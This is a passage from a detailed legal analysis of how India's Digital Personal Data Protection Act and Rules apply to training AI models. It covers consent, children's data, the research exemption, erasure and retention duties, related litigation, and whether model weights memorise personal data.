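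The business assurances do not help Meera, who uses the consumer service under terms she cannot negotiate. According to iSPIRT, millions of users have clicked "I Agree" on platforms, or signed up for workplace tools, whose terms of service permitted AI training. Once section 6 is in force, that click will not be enough if the permission appears only in the terms, because Rule 3 requires a standalone notice. Developers that train on Indian consumers' chats will need to ask for permission separately, leave it off by default, and let users refuse with little or no disadvantage.

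Even if the consent request is perfect, Meera's consent does not cover her brother when she tells the assistant about his diabetes. Section 7(a) does not cover him either, because it concerns data that a person provides about herself. For the conversation itself, the developer might argue that it is merely Meera's tool and that section 3(c)(i) excludes data an individual processes for personal purposes. That argument fails for training, because the developer chooses the purpose. To train on the chats, the developer would have to remove other people's details or rely on an exemption. Pattern-matching filters would not be enough, since they would catch the brother's phone number but miss his illness.

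### Typing as voluntary disclosure

Section 7(a) lets a fiduciary use data that a person has "voluntarily provided" for the specified purpose, unless she has indicated that she does not consent. In one illustration, a woman messages an estate broker for help finding a flat. The broker may use her details to look for one, and must stop when she no longer needs help. Asking a chatbot a question is very similar, so section 7(a) probably covers answering Meera without a formal consent request.

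A developer could try to stretch the clause to cover training, because the developer's own notice defines the specified purpose. If the notice mentions training on conversations and Meera keeps typing without objecting, she has arguably provided her data voluntarily for that purpose. Users would then have to opt out of training, even though the law is opt-in.

The wording of section 7(a) leaves room for the argument, but accepting it would make most of section 6 pointless, since any company could post a notice and treat silence as consent. In both illustrations to section 7(a), the person also asked for what her data is used to provide, a receipt in one and a flat in the other, whereas people don't open an assistant in order to train it. The clause would fit better if Meera pressed a button to send the developer a bad answer so that it could improve the model.

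### Consent given before May 2027

If people consented before the Act commenced, section 5(2) lets the fiduciary continue processing their data until they withdraw consent, but requires it to notify them "as soon as it is reasonably practicable" of the data, the purpose and their rights. Under section 1(2), commencement here means the date section 5 takes effect, so any consent given before 13 May 2027 can qualify.

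The Act defines consent only in section 6. If consent given before the Act took effect had to meet every test in section 6(1), as well as Rule 3's requirement of a separate notice, very little of it would survive and section 5(2) would apply to almost nothing. A looser standard therefore seems right for the form of the request. But section 5(2) still requires that the person "has given her consent", and a user who never touched a default setting has not given consent.

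A developer has reason to ask its users for broad permission now, while the looser standard may apply. It will have to tell them afterwards what it did with their conversations, and any of them can then withdraw consent. Section 5(2) does not cover scraped text, because the people whose data it contains never consented.

### Consent managers

Section 6(7) allows Meera to deal with the developer through a consent manager. Under the Rules made by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the consent manager must be a company incorporated in India, act in a fiduciary capacity towards her, and avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want her data. It must be unable to read the data that passes through its platform. It must record every consent she gives, refuses or withdraws, keep those records for at least seven years, and give her a machine-readable copy if she asks.

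A consent manager's platform could show an assistant's user the training permission on a neutral screen beside her other permissions, and the record would help the developer prove consent if she disputed it. In the Rules' example, a bank requests a customer's statement through the platform, and she tells another bank to send it. A developer could request records for training in the same way, one person at a time. Neither section 6 nor Rule 4 expressly requires a developer to join a platform, and a consent manager cannot find the people named in a web crawl.

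### Users under eighteen

Section 9(1) requires verifiable consent from a parent before a fiduciary processes "any personal data of a child". A sixteen-year-old is a child under the Act, so if she asks an assistant for help with her homework, the duty covers answering her as well as training on the chat. The word "any" also suggests that a developer cannot rely on section 7(a) by treating what she types as voluntarily disclosed.

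Some countries bar minors from certain services altogether. India is among those that make minors' access depend on a parent's consent, according to Economic Laws Practice's *Verifiable consent for processing personal data of children under the DPDP Act* (2026). Rule 10 requires the developer to confirm that the person claiming to be the parent is an identifiable adult, using reliable details it already holds, details that person supplies, or a virtual token from an authorised body such as a digital locker provider. The rule does not spell out any check that the person is the child's parent. By contrast, when an adult with a disability has a lawful guardian, Rule 11 requires the developer to verify that a court or designated authority appointed the guardian.

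In each of the rule's four examples, either the child discloses her age or the parent opens the account. Neither will happen when a teenager wants to avoid involving her parents. Section 9(1) has no exception for a child who lies about her age, so a cautious developer may start checking every user's age and collect more data about adults too.

Section 9(3) bans "tracking or behavioural monitoring of children" and advertising targeted at them, even with a parent's consent. The Act defines neither tracking nor monitoring. Fine-tuning on only the text of a child's question does not obviously involve either. A memory feature that builds a profile of the child over several months comes much closer, as does a training method that learns which replies keep the child talking. Section 9(2) also bans processing likely to harm a child's well-being, which could apply to that training method.

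Rule 12 lifts the parental consent duty and the tracking ban for certain bodies and purposes. Clinics and schools are exempt within limits. A school, for example, may track pupils for its educational activities. If a school gives its pupils an AI tutor, the exemption probably covers the vendor monitoring their progress on the school's behalf, but it would not cover the vendor using their chats to train a product for other customers. The government can also lower the age threshold for a particular fiduciary under section 9(5) if it is satisfied that the fiduciary's processing is "verifiably safe".

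Breaches of the duties to children carry penalties of up to ₹200 crore, four times the ordinary ceiling. As a precaution, developers can leave under-18 accounts out of training, but they cannot exclude children's data from the web corpus in the same way. The Act does not cover a teenager's own public posts, but it does cover her classmates' posts about her, and nobody will obtain her parents' verified consent for those.

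### Is pretraining research?

Section 17(2)(b) exempts processing from the whole Act where it is "necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes", so a developer whose training qualified would avoid all these difficulties. To qualify, the fiduciary must not use the personal data "to take any decision specific to a Data Principal", and it must meet standards that the government prescribes.

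The standards in the Second Schedule to the Rules require the processing to be lawful, serve the research purpose and use only the personal data necessary for it. The researcher must make reasonable efforts to keep the data complete, accurate and consistent. The researcher must also protect the data, keep it only as long as the purpose or the law requires, and be accountable for meeting these standards.

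Most organised companies could try to meet these general standards, but some are hard to apply to web text. For example, a crawler copies a false rumour about Meera without any effort to ensure accuracy. The lawfulness standard could also require compliance with other statutes, so a developer that scraped a site in breach of the Information Technology Act might lose the exemption.

**Necessity.** Personal data that is hard to avoid is not always necessary. Developers can fairly argue that nobody can assemble trillions of words of human writing without personal details, and that a model needs information about real people to answer ordinary questions. But training on Meera's home address teaches the model nothing useful about language or the world. A developer would be in a stronger position if it had removed the personal data it reasonably could, and could show that removing more would damage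 the research.

**Decisions.** Pretraining involves no decision about Meera. But if a landlord later asks the finished assistant about her and it repeats something it memorised from the newspaper article, her personal data has contributed to a decision about her. On one reading, only the developer's plans when it trains matter, so a developer that forbids such uses would meet the condition. On a stricter reading, the exemption depends on what every customer does, so a developer that publishes its weights could never be sure of qualifying. The words "is not to be used" fit the first reading better, though a developer that knows its customers screen tenants with the model could hardly rely on that reading.

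Rule 16 complicates this because it omits the Act's condition about decisions. As the rule is worded, the Act does not apply to processing that is necessary for research and meets the standards in the Second Schedule. Developers still cannot ignore the condition, because a rule made under an Act cannot remove a condition that Parliament wrote into the Act. The safer course is to apply both texts together.

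Before the government issued the Rules, the Future of Privacy Forum found it unclear whether the Act's research exemption would reach private companies or only academic institutions. The Rules did not settle this, because neither they nor the Act define research, and the standards do not mention universities, public benefit or publication. By comparison, Singapore's law requires a clear public benefit before an organisation can use personal data for research without consent, and Japan's exemption for data from academic institutions excludes purely commercial processing. An Indian court could infer from the absence of such limits that Parliament meant to include industrial research.

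Developers can also argue that pretraining serves "statistical purposes", because estimating the probability of each next token from a large body of text is statistics in the technical sense. In data protection, however, the phrase normally suggests results about groups, such as an average income or a disease rate, and a model that can output one woman's address is not that kind of result.

The purpose of the processing seems the best guide to whether the research exemption applies. A university or company team that trains a model to test a new method, and never offers it to the public, has a good case for the exemption. A company that pretrains a model to sell access to it is making a product, even if the work involves a lot of research. If research and development were enough, a credit-scoring firm or an advertising network could claim the exemption for much of its work, and the consent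 rule would mean little. Many models begin as experiments and later become products. The developer would then need another ground for keeping the personal data, because it no longer keeps it for research.

### Relief by government notification

The Act may raise startups' costs by 10–20% and slow their product development, according to NDTV. Section 17(3) lets the government exempt "certain Data Fiduciaries", including startups, from the duties on notice, accuracy, erasure when the purpose ends, and access, along with the extra duties on large fiduciaries. The government must consider the volume and nature of the data they process. A startup here means an Indian private company or partnership that the government recognises as one.

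An exemption under section 17(3) would not lift section 4 or section 6, so an AI startup would still need consent for its training data. The startup would be wise to give notice even if exempt from the duty to do so, because consent must be informed and section 6(10) still requires proof of notice. A company that trains on a large part of the web would also struggle to argue that the volume of its data justified an exemption.

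Section 17(5) is far broader. For five years from commencement, the government may exempt any fiduciary or class of fiduciaries from "any provision of this Act" for whatever period it chooses. The clause has no size limit and no list of acceptable reasons, so the government could exempt a foreign company with billions in revenue. If the five years run from the date section 17 takes effect, the power lasts until May 2032. The clause sets no maximum length for exemptions, so one might continue after that date.

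Economic Laws Practice's *Same rules different realities MSMEs under the DPDP Act* (2025) describes this power as especially important for small businesses. IAMAI wants the government to use the same power for AI training. An exemption from section 4 alone would remove the need for consent while keeping the security and erasure duties. That would be narrower and more defensible than exempting developers from the whole Act.

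The Board would be a weak check on either power because the government appoints its members. Economic Laws Practice's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) argues that this could prevent the Board from scrutinising the government's exemptions independently. A challenge would be more likely to succeed in the constitutional courts, if at all. Section 17 is not yet in force, and there are no reports of a notification under section 17(3) or 17(5) for AI developers or anyone else.

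Section 17(1)(d) provides a further exemption, which needs no government notification. It frees a business in India from most of the Act's duties when it processes the data of people abroad under a contract with someone outside the country. The business remains responsible for its processors and for security. An Indian contractor that labels French users' conversations, or fine-tunes a model on them, for a French developer could rely on this exemption, but a developer in Bengaluru that scrapes data about French people for its own model could not, because it has no such contract.

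### The DEPA handbook

On 30 October 2026 the IT ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, unveiled a handbook on using the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training. The ministry prepared it with iSPIRT. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) describes a draft national framework that would let companies and researchers train on data held by hospitals, banks and public agencies.

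An older branch of DEPA already moves one person's financial records between institutions with her consent, through intermediaries called account aggregators. The training framework instead handles de-identified data in bulk. It relies on a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, secure computing environments and the statistical technique of differential privacy. Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) reports that the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said the model goes to the data, rather than the data to the model.

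A hospital and a developer would first sign an electronic contract specifying which data the developer may use, for what purpose and on what conditions. The developer would then train its model without seeing the hospital's raw records, inside a hardware-protected environment called a "clean room". An audit trail would record the permissions and the use of the data, and the developer would take away the trained model.

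Without a further safeguard, the model might still have memorised a patient's record. Differential privacy limits that risk. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here ε limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping each record's influence on the weights and adding random noise during training. The protection depends heavily on the values chosen. An ε of 0.1 limits the change in odds to a factor of about 1.1, while an ε of 8 allows a factor of nearly 3,000. More noise gives better privacy but usually makes the model less accurate.

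The handbook is a draft for discussion and changes no provision of the Act. Following it may not take the hospital's data outside the Act either. The draft warns that "simple anonymization won't work", partly because someone could re-identify the people in the data. Data about an identifiable person is personal data, so the hospital would still need a ground to use records that patients gave it for treatment. Differential privacy and clean rooms help with the security duty and limit what leaves the hospital, but neither is a ground under section 4. The research exemption is the most plausible route for a cancer-detection model, but is much less plausible for a bank's commercial lending model.

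iSPIRT accepts that consent remains necessary where the law requires it, but argues against making it the only safeguard. It cites a Canadian stroke registry that asked patients to opt in. In-hospital mortality was 6.9% among those who consented and 21.7% among those who did not, so the registry badly under-represented the sickest patients. This is good evidence that opt-in consent can distort medical data. It supports a research exemption for medical registries more than it supports commercial training on personal data in general. iSPIRT also claims that consent gives AI companies "legal immunity", which is not true under the Act, since a fiduciary with valid consent still has duties on security and erasure.

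The handbook also proposes data collaboratives, through which people could pool their data and bargain with developers over terms and payment. Critics had complained that the framework benefits institutions and model builders and overlooks the people whose data is used. Collaboratives would address part of that complaint, but only if patients can join one and refuse a deal.

DEPA would likely be used to adapt existing foundation models. iSPIRT's *Open House on DPI for AI #4* and other posts in the series argue that Indian companies cannot catch up by copying the web-scale approach, and that relatively small amounts of local data can greatly reduce the data and computing power they need. A developer could take its pretrained model into a hospital's clean room and fine-tune it on Indian patients' records. DEPA would give the developer no new permission to use the web text it had scraped for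 pretraining, or its users' chats.

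## How long data must be kept and when it must be erased

If Meera withdraws her consent to training on her chats, the Act can require the developer to stop processing her data (section 6), erase it without being asked (section 8(7)), and erase it when she asks (section 12). Each duty has its own trigger and exceptions, and none of them does much to help someone whose details a crawler found on a forum. The Rules, by contrast, require data fiduciaries to keep personal data for at least a year.

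### Three duties to give up data

Section 6(4), as published on India Code, lets a person withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be about as easy as consenting was. If Meera consented to training with one switch, the developer cannot make her send an e-mail to withdraw. Once she withdraws, section 6(6) requires the developer to stop processing her data, and to make its processors stop, within "a reasonable time".

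In the Act's example, a telecom customer who used to get her bills by e-mail chooses to receive them only in an app. The company and the contractor that e-mails its bills must stop processing her data for that purpose, but nothing suggests that the company must stop billing her. Meera can likewise withdraw her consent to training and keep her account.

The Act does not define a reasonable time. A developer can drop a user's conversations from the next fine-tuning run almost immediately. Removing them from a run already under way is harder, because the software may have shuffled the text into batches spread over many machines. But the run could still skip the remaining batches that contain the user's text, so a reasonable time should not extend to the end of a run that takes months.

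Section 8(7) requires a fiduciary to erase personal data, even without a request, once the person withdraws consent or the fiduciary can reasonably conclude that the specified purpose has ended, whichever happens first, unless it must keep the data to comply with a law. For example, an online marketplace may not keep a woman's data after helping her sell her car, but a bank must keep a former customer's identity records for ten years because banking law requires it.

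The fiduciary must also make its processors erase the data it gave them. Section 8(7) does not extend this duty to data shared with other fiduciaries. If the developer shared Meera's chats with a research partner that decides for itself how to use them, she can learn the partner's name under section 11, but she will have to seek erasure from the partner herself.

The duty to "cease processing" in section 6(6) is better read as a rule about using data, and section 8(7) as a rule about erasing copies. Storage counts as processing, so section 6(6) read literally would already require deleting every copy, and section 8(7) would add little.

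**Erasing on request.** Under section 12(3), Meera can ask for erasure while her consent still stands and before the purpose has ended. The developer may refuse if it needs the data for the specified purpose or to comply with a law. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's Rules require the developer to publish how to make a request and which particulars, such as a username, it needs to identify her. Neither section 12 nor the Rules set a deadline for erasure, and the ninety-day limit in Rule 14 applies to answering grievances. Meera can also nominate someone to exercise her rights if she dies or becomes incapacitated.

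Section 17(4) exempts the State from both erasure duties, so a public agency that trains a model on citizens' records need not erase them under either section. A startup that the government exempts under section 17(3) does not have to follow section 8(7), but it must still stop processing a user's data when she withdraws consent and erase it when she asks.

### People who never consented

Section 12(1) gives a person the right to erasure of personal data "for the processing of which she has previously given consent", including data she volunteered under section 7(a). The right therefore covers Meera's chats whether the developer relies on consent or section 7(a). It does not cover the newspaper article or the address that a stranger posted.

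A regulator would probably also apply this condition to section 12(3), which contains the duty to erase. That section sets out how to use the right that section 12(1) creates, and Rule 14(2) describes a request to a fiduciary "to whom she has previously given consent". However, section 12(3) does not repeat the condition, so one could argue that it protects everyone.

Section 8(7) also does not help a person whose data a developer used without notice or consent. She has no consent to withdraw, and there is no specified purpose because that means the purpose stated in a notice. The provision's purpose test concerns purposes that have come to an end, so it would be a strained reading to argue that a purpose nobody specified is not being served and the developer must therefore erase her data at once.

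She has a much better argument under section 4, which forbids processing without a legal ground. If no exemption applies, the developer breaks the law for as long as it stores her address without such a ground after 13 May 2027. It must therefore delete the address or find a ground, but she cannot enforce that duty through an erasure request.

| Record | Withdraw consent | Request erasure | Complain of unlawful processing |
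|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | No, outside the Act | No | No |
| Newspaper article | No, she never gave it | No | Yes |
| Entry as a company director | No, probably outside the Act | No | No |
| Home address posted by a stranger | No, she never gave it | No | Yes |
| Chats with the assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer breaches a duty |

A data principal who wants to complain must first use the developer's own grievance procedure. Section 13 gives her this right whether or not she consented, though Rule 14(2) could be misread as limiting it to people who consented. The developer sets its own deadline for responding, which can be up to ninety days. Only after that can she go to the Board, if the government has appointed its members by then. The Board has six months to complete an inquiry and can extend that by three months at a time.

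She will also find it hard to prove her case. Section 11 gives people a right to a summary of their data, but with the same consent condition as section 12, so she cannot make the developer tell her whether her address is in the corpus. She could ask the assistant where she lives and save the answer, but a correct answer might have come from a web search, and a refusal would not show whether the corpus contains her address. The Board could find out, since section 28 lets it inspect data and summon witnesses. But it can also impose costs on a complainant if it thinks her complaint is false or frivolous, which may deter people who can only guess what a developer holds.

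If she wins, the Board can issue binding directions under section 27(2), and an order to delete her address from the corpus seems well within that power. It can fine the developer only if the breach is "significant". Any fine goes to the government, and the Act gives her no compensation. The Board may also accept a voluntary undertaking from the developer, for instance to delete her address by a certain date, which prevents further proceedings on that matter as long as the developer complies.

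A developer that asks its users for permission must handle their withdrawals and erasure requests, while one that scrapes strangers' data without permission receives no such requests. The developer that scrapes faces a penalty of up to ₹50 crore for unlawful processing, but only if someone discovers the scraping and a functioning Board acts.

### When the purpose is improving models

Suppose Meera agreed to a notice saying a developer would use her conversations to train and improve its models. She later asks it to erase one conversation but leaves the training permission on. The developer replies that it still needs the conversation because there is always another model to improve. If that reason is sufficient, her request can never succeed. The purpose would also never end under section 8(7), so the developer could keep the conversation until she withdrew consent.

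Whether section 12's exception lets a developer keep a conversation depends on whether "necessary" applies to that conversation or to conversations of its kind. Fine-tuning requires many conversations, but removing one from several million will make no measurable difference, so the exception will rarely help a developer that must show it needs a particular one. But if the developer only has to need conversations of that kind, any company could avoid erasing data under section 12 by writing a broad notice.

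The wording favours the narrower test. Section 12(3) requires erasure unless "retention of the same" is necessary, and "the same" refers to the data she has asked the developer to erase. A developer might still meet that test if it needed the exact exchange to investigate a dangerous answer and its notice had mentioned such investigations.

The possibility that millions of users might request erasure at once is a weaker objection than it seems. The developer would lose a useful dataset, but it could collect another from users willing to let it keep their conversations. The Act does not guarantee that a developer can still achieve its purpose after people change their minds.

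If Meera withdraws her consent to training, section 8(7) requires the developer to erase her data unless a law requires keeping it. This gives her a stronger position than an erasure request, because the developer can no longer keep the data for its own purpose. The Act does not state whether she can withdraw consent for only one conversation.

### Training that has already happened

Under section 6(5), withdrawing consent "shall not affect the legality" of processing based on that consent before the withdrawal. If the developer fine-tuned a model on Meera's chats in September and she withdrew her consent in October, the September run remains lawful.

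Section 6(5) covers only past processing, so it does not allow the developer to put the same chats into a November run. It also applies only if the earlier consent was valid. A developer that relied on a sentence in its terms of service had no consent for the September run, and section 6(5) does not make that run lawful. Even if the run was lawful, whether the developer may keep using the resulting weights depends on whether they contain personal data.

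### The duty to keep data for a year

Rule 8(3) requires a data fiduciary of any size to keep personal data, "associated traffic data and other logs of the processing" for at least one year from the date of the processing. In the Rules' example, a customer buys an e-book, and the platform must keep her order details, personal data and logs for a year from the transaction even if she deletes her account.

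For an AI assistant, this covers the text of Meera's conversations wherever it is data about her, not only a record that she used the service. A request for a poem about rain may contain nothing personal, but separating such messages from the rest would be harder than keeping everything. Some developers delete conversations within weeks or offer a mode that does not store them. Read literally, Rule 8(3) would not allow either practice for Indian users.

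Business contracts have the same problem. In another of the Rules' examples, a company that stores customer records with a cloud provider must ensure that the provider also keeps the data and logs for at least a year. An Indian bank would apparently breach the rule if it had its AI supplier store nothing.

The data is kept so that the government can access it. The Seventh Schedule lists the purposes: use by the State in the interest of sovereignty, integrity or security, carrying out legal functions and disclosures, and assessing which companies should have extra duties. Rule 23 lets the government demand information for these purposes and, where disclosure could harm sovereignty or security, forbid the company from telling the person concerned. These provisions do not permit the developer to train on the stored chats after consent has ended.

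Rule 8(3) visibly conflicts with the Act. In the Act's example under section 8(7), an online marketplace "shall no longer retain" a car seller's data once the sale is over, but in the Rules' example, an e-book platform must keep its customer's data for a year after an equally complete sale. The usual way to reconcile them would be to treat Rule 8(3) as a "law for the time being in force", so that retention under it falls within the exception to section 8(7).

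The problem is that the government would then have used a rule to widen an exception in the very Act that authorises the rule. Section 40 allows only rules that are "not inconsistent" with the Act and carry out its purposes. The specific power it gives here is to set when a purpose counts as over, which is also the heading of Rule 8. A challenger could argue that a compulsory minimum retention period goes beyond that power. The government could reply that the general power in section 40(1) is wide, and that section 6(6) expressly refers to processing "required or authorised" by the Rules after consent ends. That reply seems enough to make the rule workable for data that a person supplied with consent, though a court might well see the marketplace example as a serious obstacle.

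The case for retention is weaker for scraped data. Rule 8(3) covers "any processing", so a developer that trained on a person's address in June 2027 would have to keep it until June 2028, even though section 4 forbids the developer to hold it. A rule cannot authorise what the Act prohibits, and section 7 does not permit general retention in case the State later wants the data. A developer that discovers such data should be able to delete it, but may want the Data Protection Board's direction first.

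Two other literal readings of Rule 8(3) lead to absurd results. If each day of storage counted as new processing, the year would never end. The rule also requires erasure after the minimum period unless another law requires longer retention, which, read literally, could force an e-mail service to delete an active customer's messages every year. The year probably runs from a distinct operation, such as a conversation or a training run, with erasure required at its end only if the data has no continuing lawful purpose.

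### Security logs and inactive accounts

Two other rules set periods, for different reasons.

| Provision | Who must comply | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 6(1)(e) | Every data fiduciary | Logs and personal data needed to detect, investigate and recover from unauthorised access | One year |
| Rule 8(3) | Every data fiduciary | Personal data, traffic data and logs of any processing | At least one year from the processing |
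| Rule 8(1) | Very large e-commerce, gaming and social media companies | Data of users who stop using the service | Erasure after three years of inactivity |

Rule 6(1)(e) is part of the security duty, for which the maximum penalty is ₹250 crore, five times the maximum for breaching Rule 8(3). It does not specify when its one-year period begins. It applies "unless compliance with any law" requires otherwise, while section 8(7) requires erasure unless compliance with a law requires retention, so each provision has an exception for the other. Rule 8(3) has no such exception, so in practice the data must be kept for the first year.

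Under the three-year rule, the purpose for holding a user's data is presumed to have ended if she neither approaches the company for the service nor exercises her rights for three years. The company must then erase her data after giving her at least 48 hours' warning, though she can stop the erasure by logging in. The rule applies to e-commerce entities and social media intermediaries with at least two crore (20 million) registered users in India, and to online gaming intermediaries with at least fifty lakh (5 million). It exempts data a user needs to access her account or any stored tokens she can exchange for money or goods.

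The Third Schedule does not list AI developers. An assistant does not appear to be a social media intermediary, which India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries define as a service that mainly connects users with one another. A social network that builds an assistant into its app would be covered, and the three-year rule would then apply to the chats. A stand-alone developer with enough Indian users could arguably be covered as an e-commerce business. The schedule takes its definition of e-commerce from the Consumer Protection Act, which includes selling services over a digital network, and a paid chatbot subscription is such a sale. The label is an awkward fit, but the definition is broad enough that a cautious lawyer would see a risk.

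Section 8(7) still applies to everyone else, but without a fixed number of years. If a user last opened an assistant in 2027, its developer would struggle to argue in 2033 that it still needs her old conversations to answer her. If she also consented to training, the developer would argue that this purpose continues even though she no longer uses the assistant, which raises the problem of open-ended purposes again.

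Even companies covered by the three-year period cannot be sure when it could first end. It runs from the user's last contact or the "commencement" of the Rules, whichever is later. Some of the Rules commenced in November 2025, but Rule 8, which sets the period, starts in May 2027. For an account abandoned in 2024, the period could end in November 2028 or May 2030. The later date is more likely, because a company could hardly comply with Rule 8 before it began.

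The government's first set of corrections to the Rules, G.S.R. 892(E) of 10 December 2025, did not resolve any of this. The notification, reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Corrigenda to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), changes phrases such as "of this Gazette" to "in the Official Gazette" and supplies a missing word in Rule 23, but leaves Rules 6 and 8 unchanged.

### One deleted chat

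Suppose Meera switches training on, talks to the assistant about a health problem, and regrets it a few months later.

| Date | Event | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | Meera consents to training in a separate notice | It may use later chats for training |
| 14 June 2027 | She has the conversation | The one-year minimum starts |
| 10 September 2027 | The developer finishes fine-tuning on the conversation | A new one-year minimum starts for this processing |
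| 1 October 2027 | She deletes the chat and withdraws consent to training | It must stop using the chat within a reasonable time, but must keep a copy |
| 14 June 2028 | A year has passed since the conversation | It could erase the chat now if it had never trained on it |
| 10 September 2028 | A year has passed since the training run | It must erase the remaining copy, unless another law requires it to keep it |

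The chat disappears from Meera's screen in October 2027 but stays on the developer's servers for more than eleven months after that. Rule 8(3) requires the developer to keep the data but not every copy of it, so the developer can promptly delete the version in the training corpus and keep a single copy in restricted storage. Because Meera consented to training, her chat is stored for almost three months longer than it otherwise would have been.

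Suppose the developer keeps training on the chat, and she complains on 1 November 2027. The developer could take until 30 January 2028 to answer. If she went to the Board the next day, the six-month inquiry would run to the end of July, after the first of the two minimum periods had ended. In a case like this she would need an interim order, which the Board can issue after hearing the developer.

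If she had started and deleted the same conversation in December 2026, no duty under the Act would have stopped the developer from erasing it immediately. It is unclear whether Rule 8(3) applies to an older chat that the developer still holds when the rule takes effect, since the processing that produced it happened earlier.

The dates assume that the main provisions start on 13 May 2027. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the ministry proposed an earlier deadline of 13 November 2026 for significant data fiduciaries, the companies that the government singles out for extra duties because of factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. The note suggested that companies operating AI systems could be among them. The November date has passed, and the ministry still gives May 2027 as the start.

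### When a foreign court orders a developer to keep chats

A court can extend retention far beyond a year. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted the logs as evidence of what the model had produced. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Its duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved in October, but it had to keep some of the logs it had already saved.

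The order came before the Act's main duties took effect, so it never conflicted with them. A similar order after May 2027 would raise the question of whether a developer could keep an Indian user's deleted chat because an American judge required it.

Section 7(e) permits processing to comply with a judgment or order "relating to claims of a contractual or civil nature" under foreign law. A copyright suit is a civil claim, so the developer would have a ground for keeping the chat. Section 6(6) lets processing continue after withdrawal of consent where the Act authorises it. Section 7(e) would not cover a foreign criminal court's order. It also would not let the developer train on the preserved chats, because that would go beyond compliance.

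The exception to the erasure duty is less clear. Section 8(7) excuses retention that is necessary to comply with "any law for the time being in force", without the words "in India" that Parliament used in section 6(6) and several other places. The omission suggests that foreign law counts. But section 38 uses the same unqualified phrase when it provides that the Act prevails over conflicting laws, and Parliament is very unlikely to have meant to override American statutes. If only Indian law counts under section 8(7), the developer would be permitted to process the chat under section 7(e) but required to erase it under section 8(7). A court would probably avoid that result by treating section 7(e) as the Indian law with which the developer is complying, although section 7(e) permits the processing and does not require it.

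Another exemption, in section 17(1)(a), lifts most duties, including both erasure duties, where processing is "necessary for enforcing any legal right or claim". The claim need not be the fiduciary's own, so the exemption could cover logs that a developer keeps because its opponents in a lawsuit need them. The retention must still be necessary, which would be easier to show for a sample of relevant chats than for all the chats that users have deleted.

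OpenAI has reportedly raised the conflict in India as well. ANI, a news agency, sued it in the Delhi High Court in 2024 for using its reports to train ChatGPT. According to LawChakra, ANI argued that publishing its news did not give OpenAI the right to copy or store it, and the court included the storage of ANI's data for training among the questions to decide. According to press reports in January 2025, OpenAI replied that it could not delete training data because US law required it to preserve the data while litigation there continued.

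That argument predates the New York order on chat logs, so it apparently rested on a litigant's general duty to preserve evidence. Section 7(e) of the Act requires a judgment or order, so a developer relying on the general duty alone would need section 17(1)(a) or the generous reading of "any law" in section 8(7).

On 24 July 2026 the court refused ANI an interim injunction. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, the court provisionally found that OpenAI's temporary storage of ANI's articles during training engaged ANI's reproduction right but was fair dealing under the Copyright Act. The judgment is expressly not a final ruling on the merits (Geist, 2026, *From CCH to ChatGPT*), and the suit continues. OpenAI therefore faces no interim order that would force it to choose which country's court to obey.

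The fair-dealing finding is not a ground under section 4 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act for holding reports about named people. It could make retention harder to defend, because a developer that wins a copyright case on the basis that its copies were temporary will have trouble convincing the Board that it needs to keep them indefinitely.

If ANI wins at trial and the court orders deletion under copyright law, section 7(e) would not excuse OpenAI from obeying, because the section only provides a ground for processing personal data under the Act.

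## Whether a trained model contains personal data

When Meera withdraws her consent to training, the developer can find her chats in its corpus and logs and erase them once the compulsory retention period is over. The model's weights are harder to deal with, because none of their billions of numbers is specific to her. The erasure duty applies to the weights only if they hold personal data about her. If they do, the developer also needs a legal ground to keep a model it trained on the newspaper article or on the address a stranger posted.

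### The Act's definitions applied to weights

The Act's definition of data, as published on India Code, covers a representation of information suited to processing "by human beings or by automated means". People cannot read a model's weights, but the weights meet this definition because computers process them every time the model runs. A compressed photograph is also data, even though people cannot view it until software decodes it.

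"Representation" is the harder word to apply. A model's weights represent something, since they determine the probability of each next token. The dispute is whether they represent the fact that Meera lives at a particular address, or only general language patterns that sometimes produce a sentence about her.

Personal data must also be about someone who is identifiable "by or in relation to such data". If a user types Meera's full name and the model completes her address, the weights may not identify her without the name in the prompt. The words "in relation to" appear to cover this case. A file of addresses indexed by customer number would be personal data for the same reason, even if the company kept the customers' names elsewhere.

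On this reading, both definitions depend largely on the factual question of whether someone can recover the information about Meera from the weights.

### How models memorise

A forum post seen once in training usually leaves little trace of its exact wording in the weights, because millions of later updates on other text change the same weights. When a passage appears hundreds of times in the corpus, the updates repeatedly push the weights in the same direction, and the model may give every word of it a high probability. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe weights as storing statistical relationships, which in cases of memorisation are strong enough for the model to generate the original work.

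*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) reviews research that found memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times an example appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Developers want some memorisation, since a model that memorised nothing could not tell a user that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Training has no separate mechanism for facts about private people.

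Researchers have known for years that language models can memorise training data. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, trace this finding to a 2019 experiment in which researchers planted unusual sequences, called canaries, in training data and then recovered them from the model. A later team extracted about 600 memorised examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Neel and Chang also describe theoretical work showing that when data contains many rare cases, an accurate model has to memorise some of them. The web has many such cases, including people mentioned on only one or two pages.

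### How researchers measure it

The usual test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 words. The extraction rate is the share of passages the model completes exactly.

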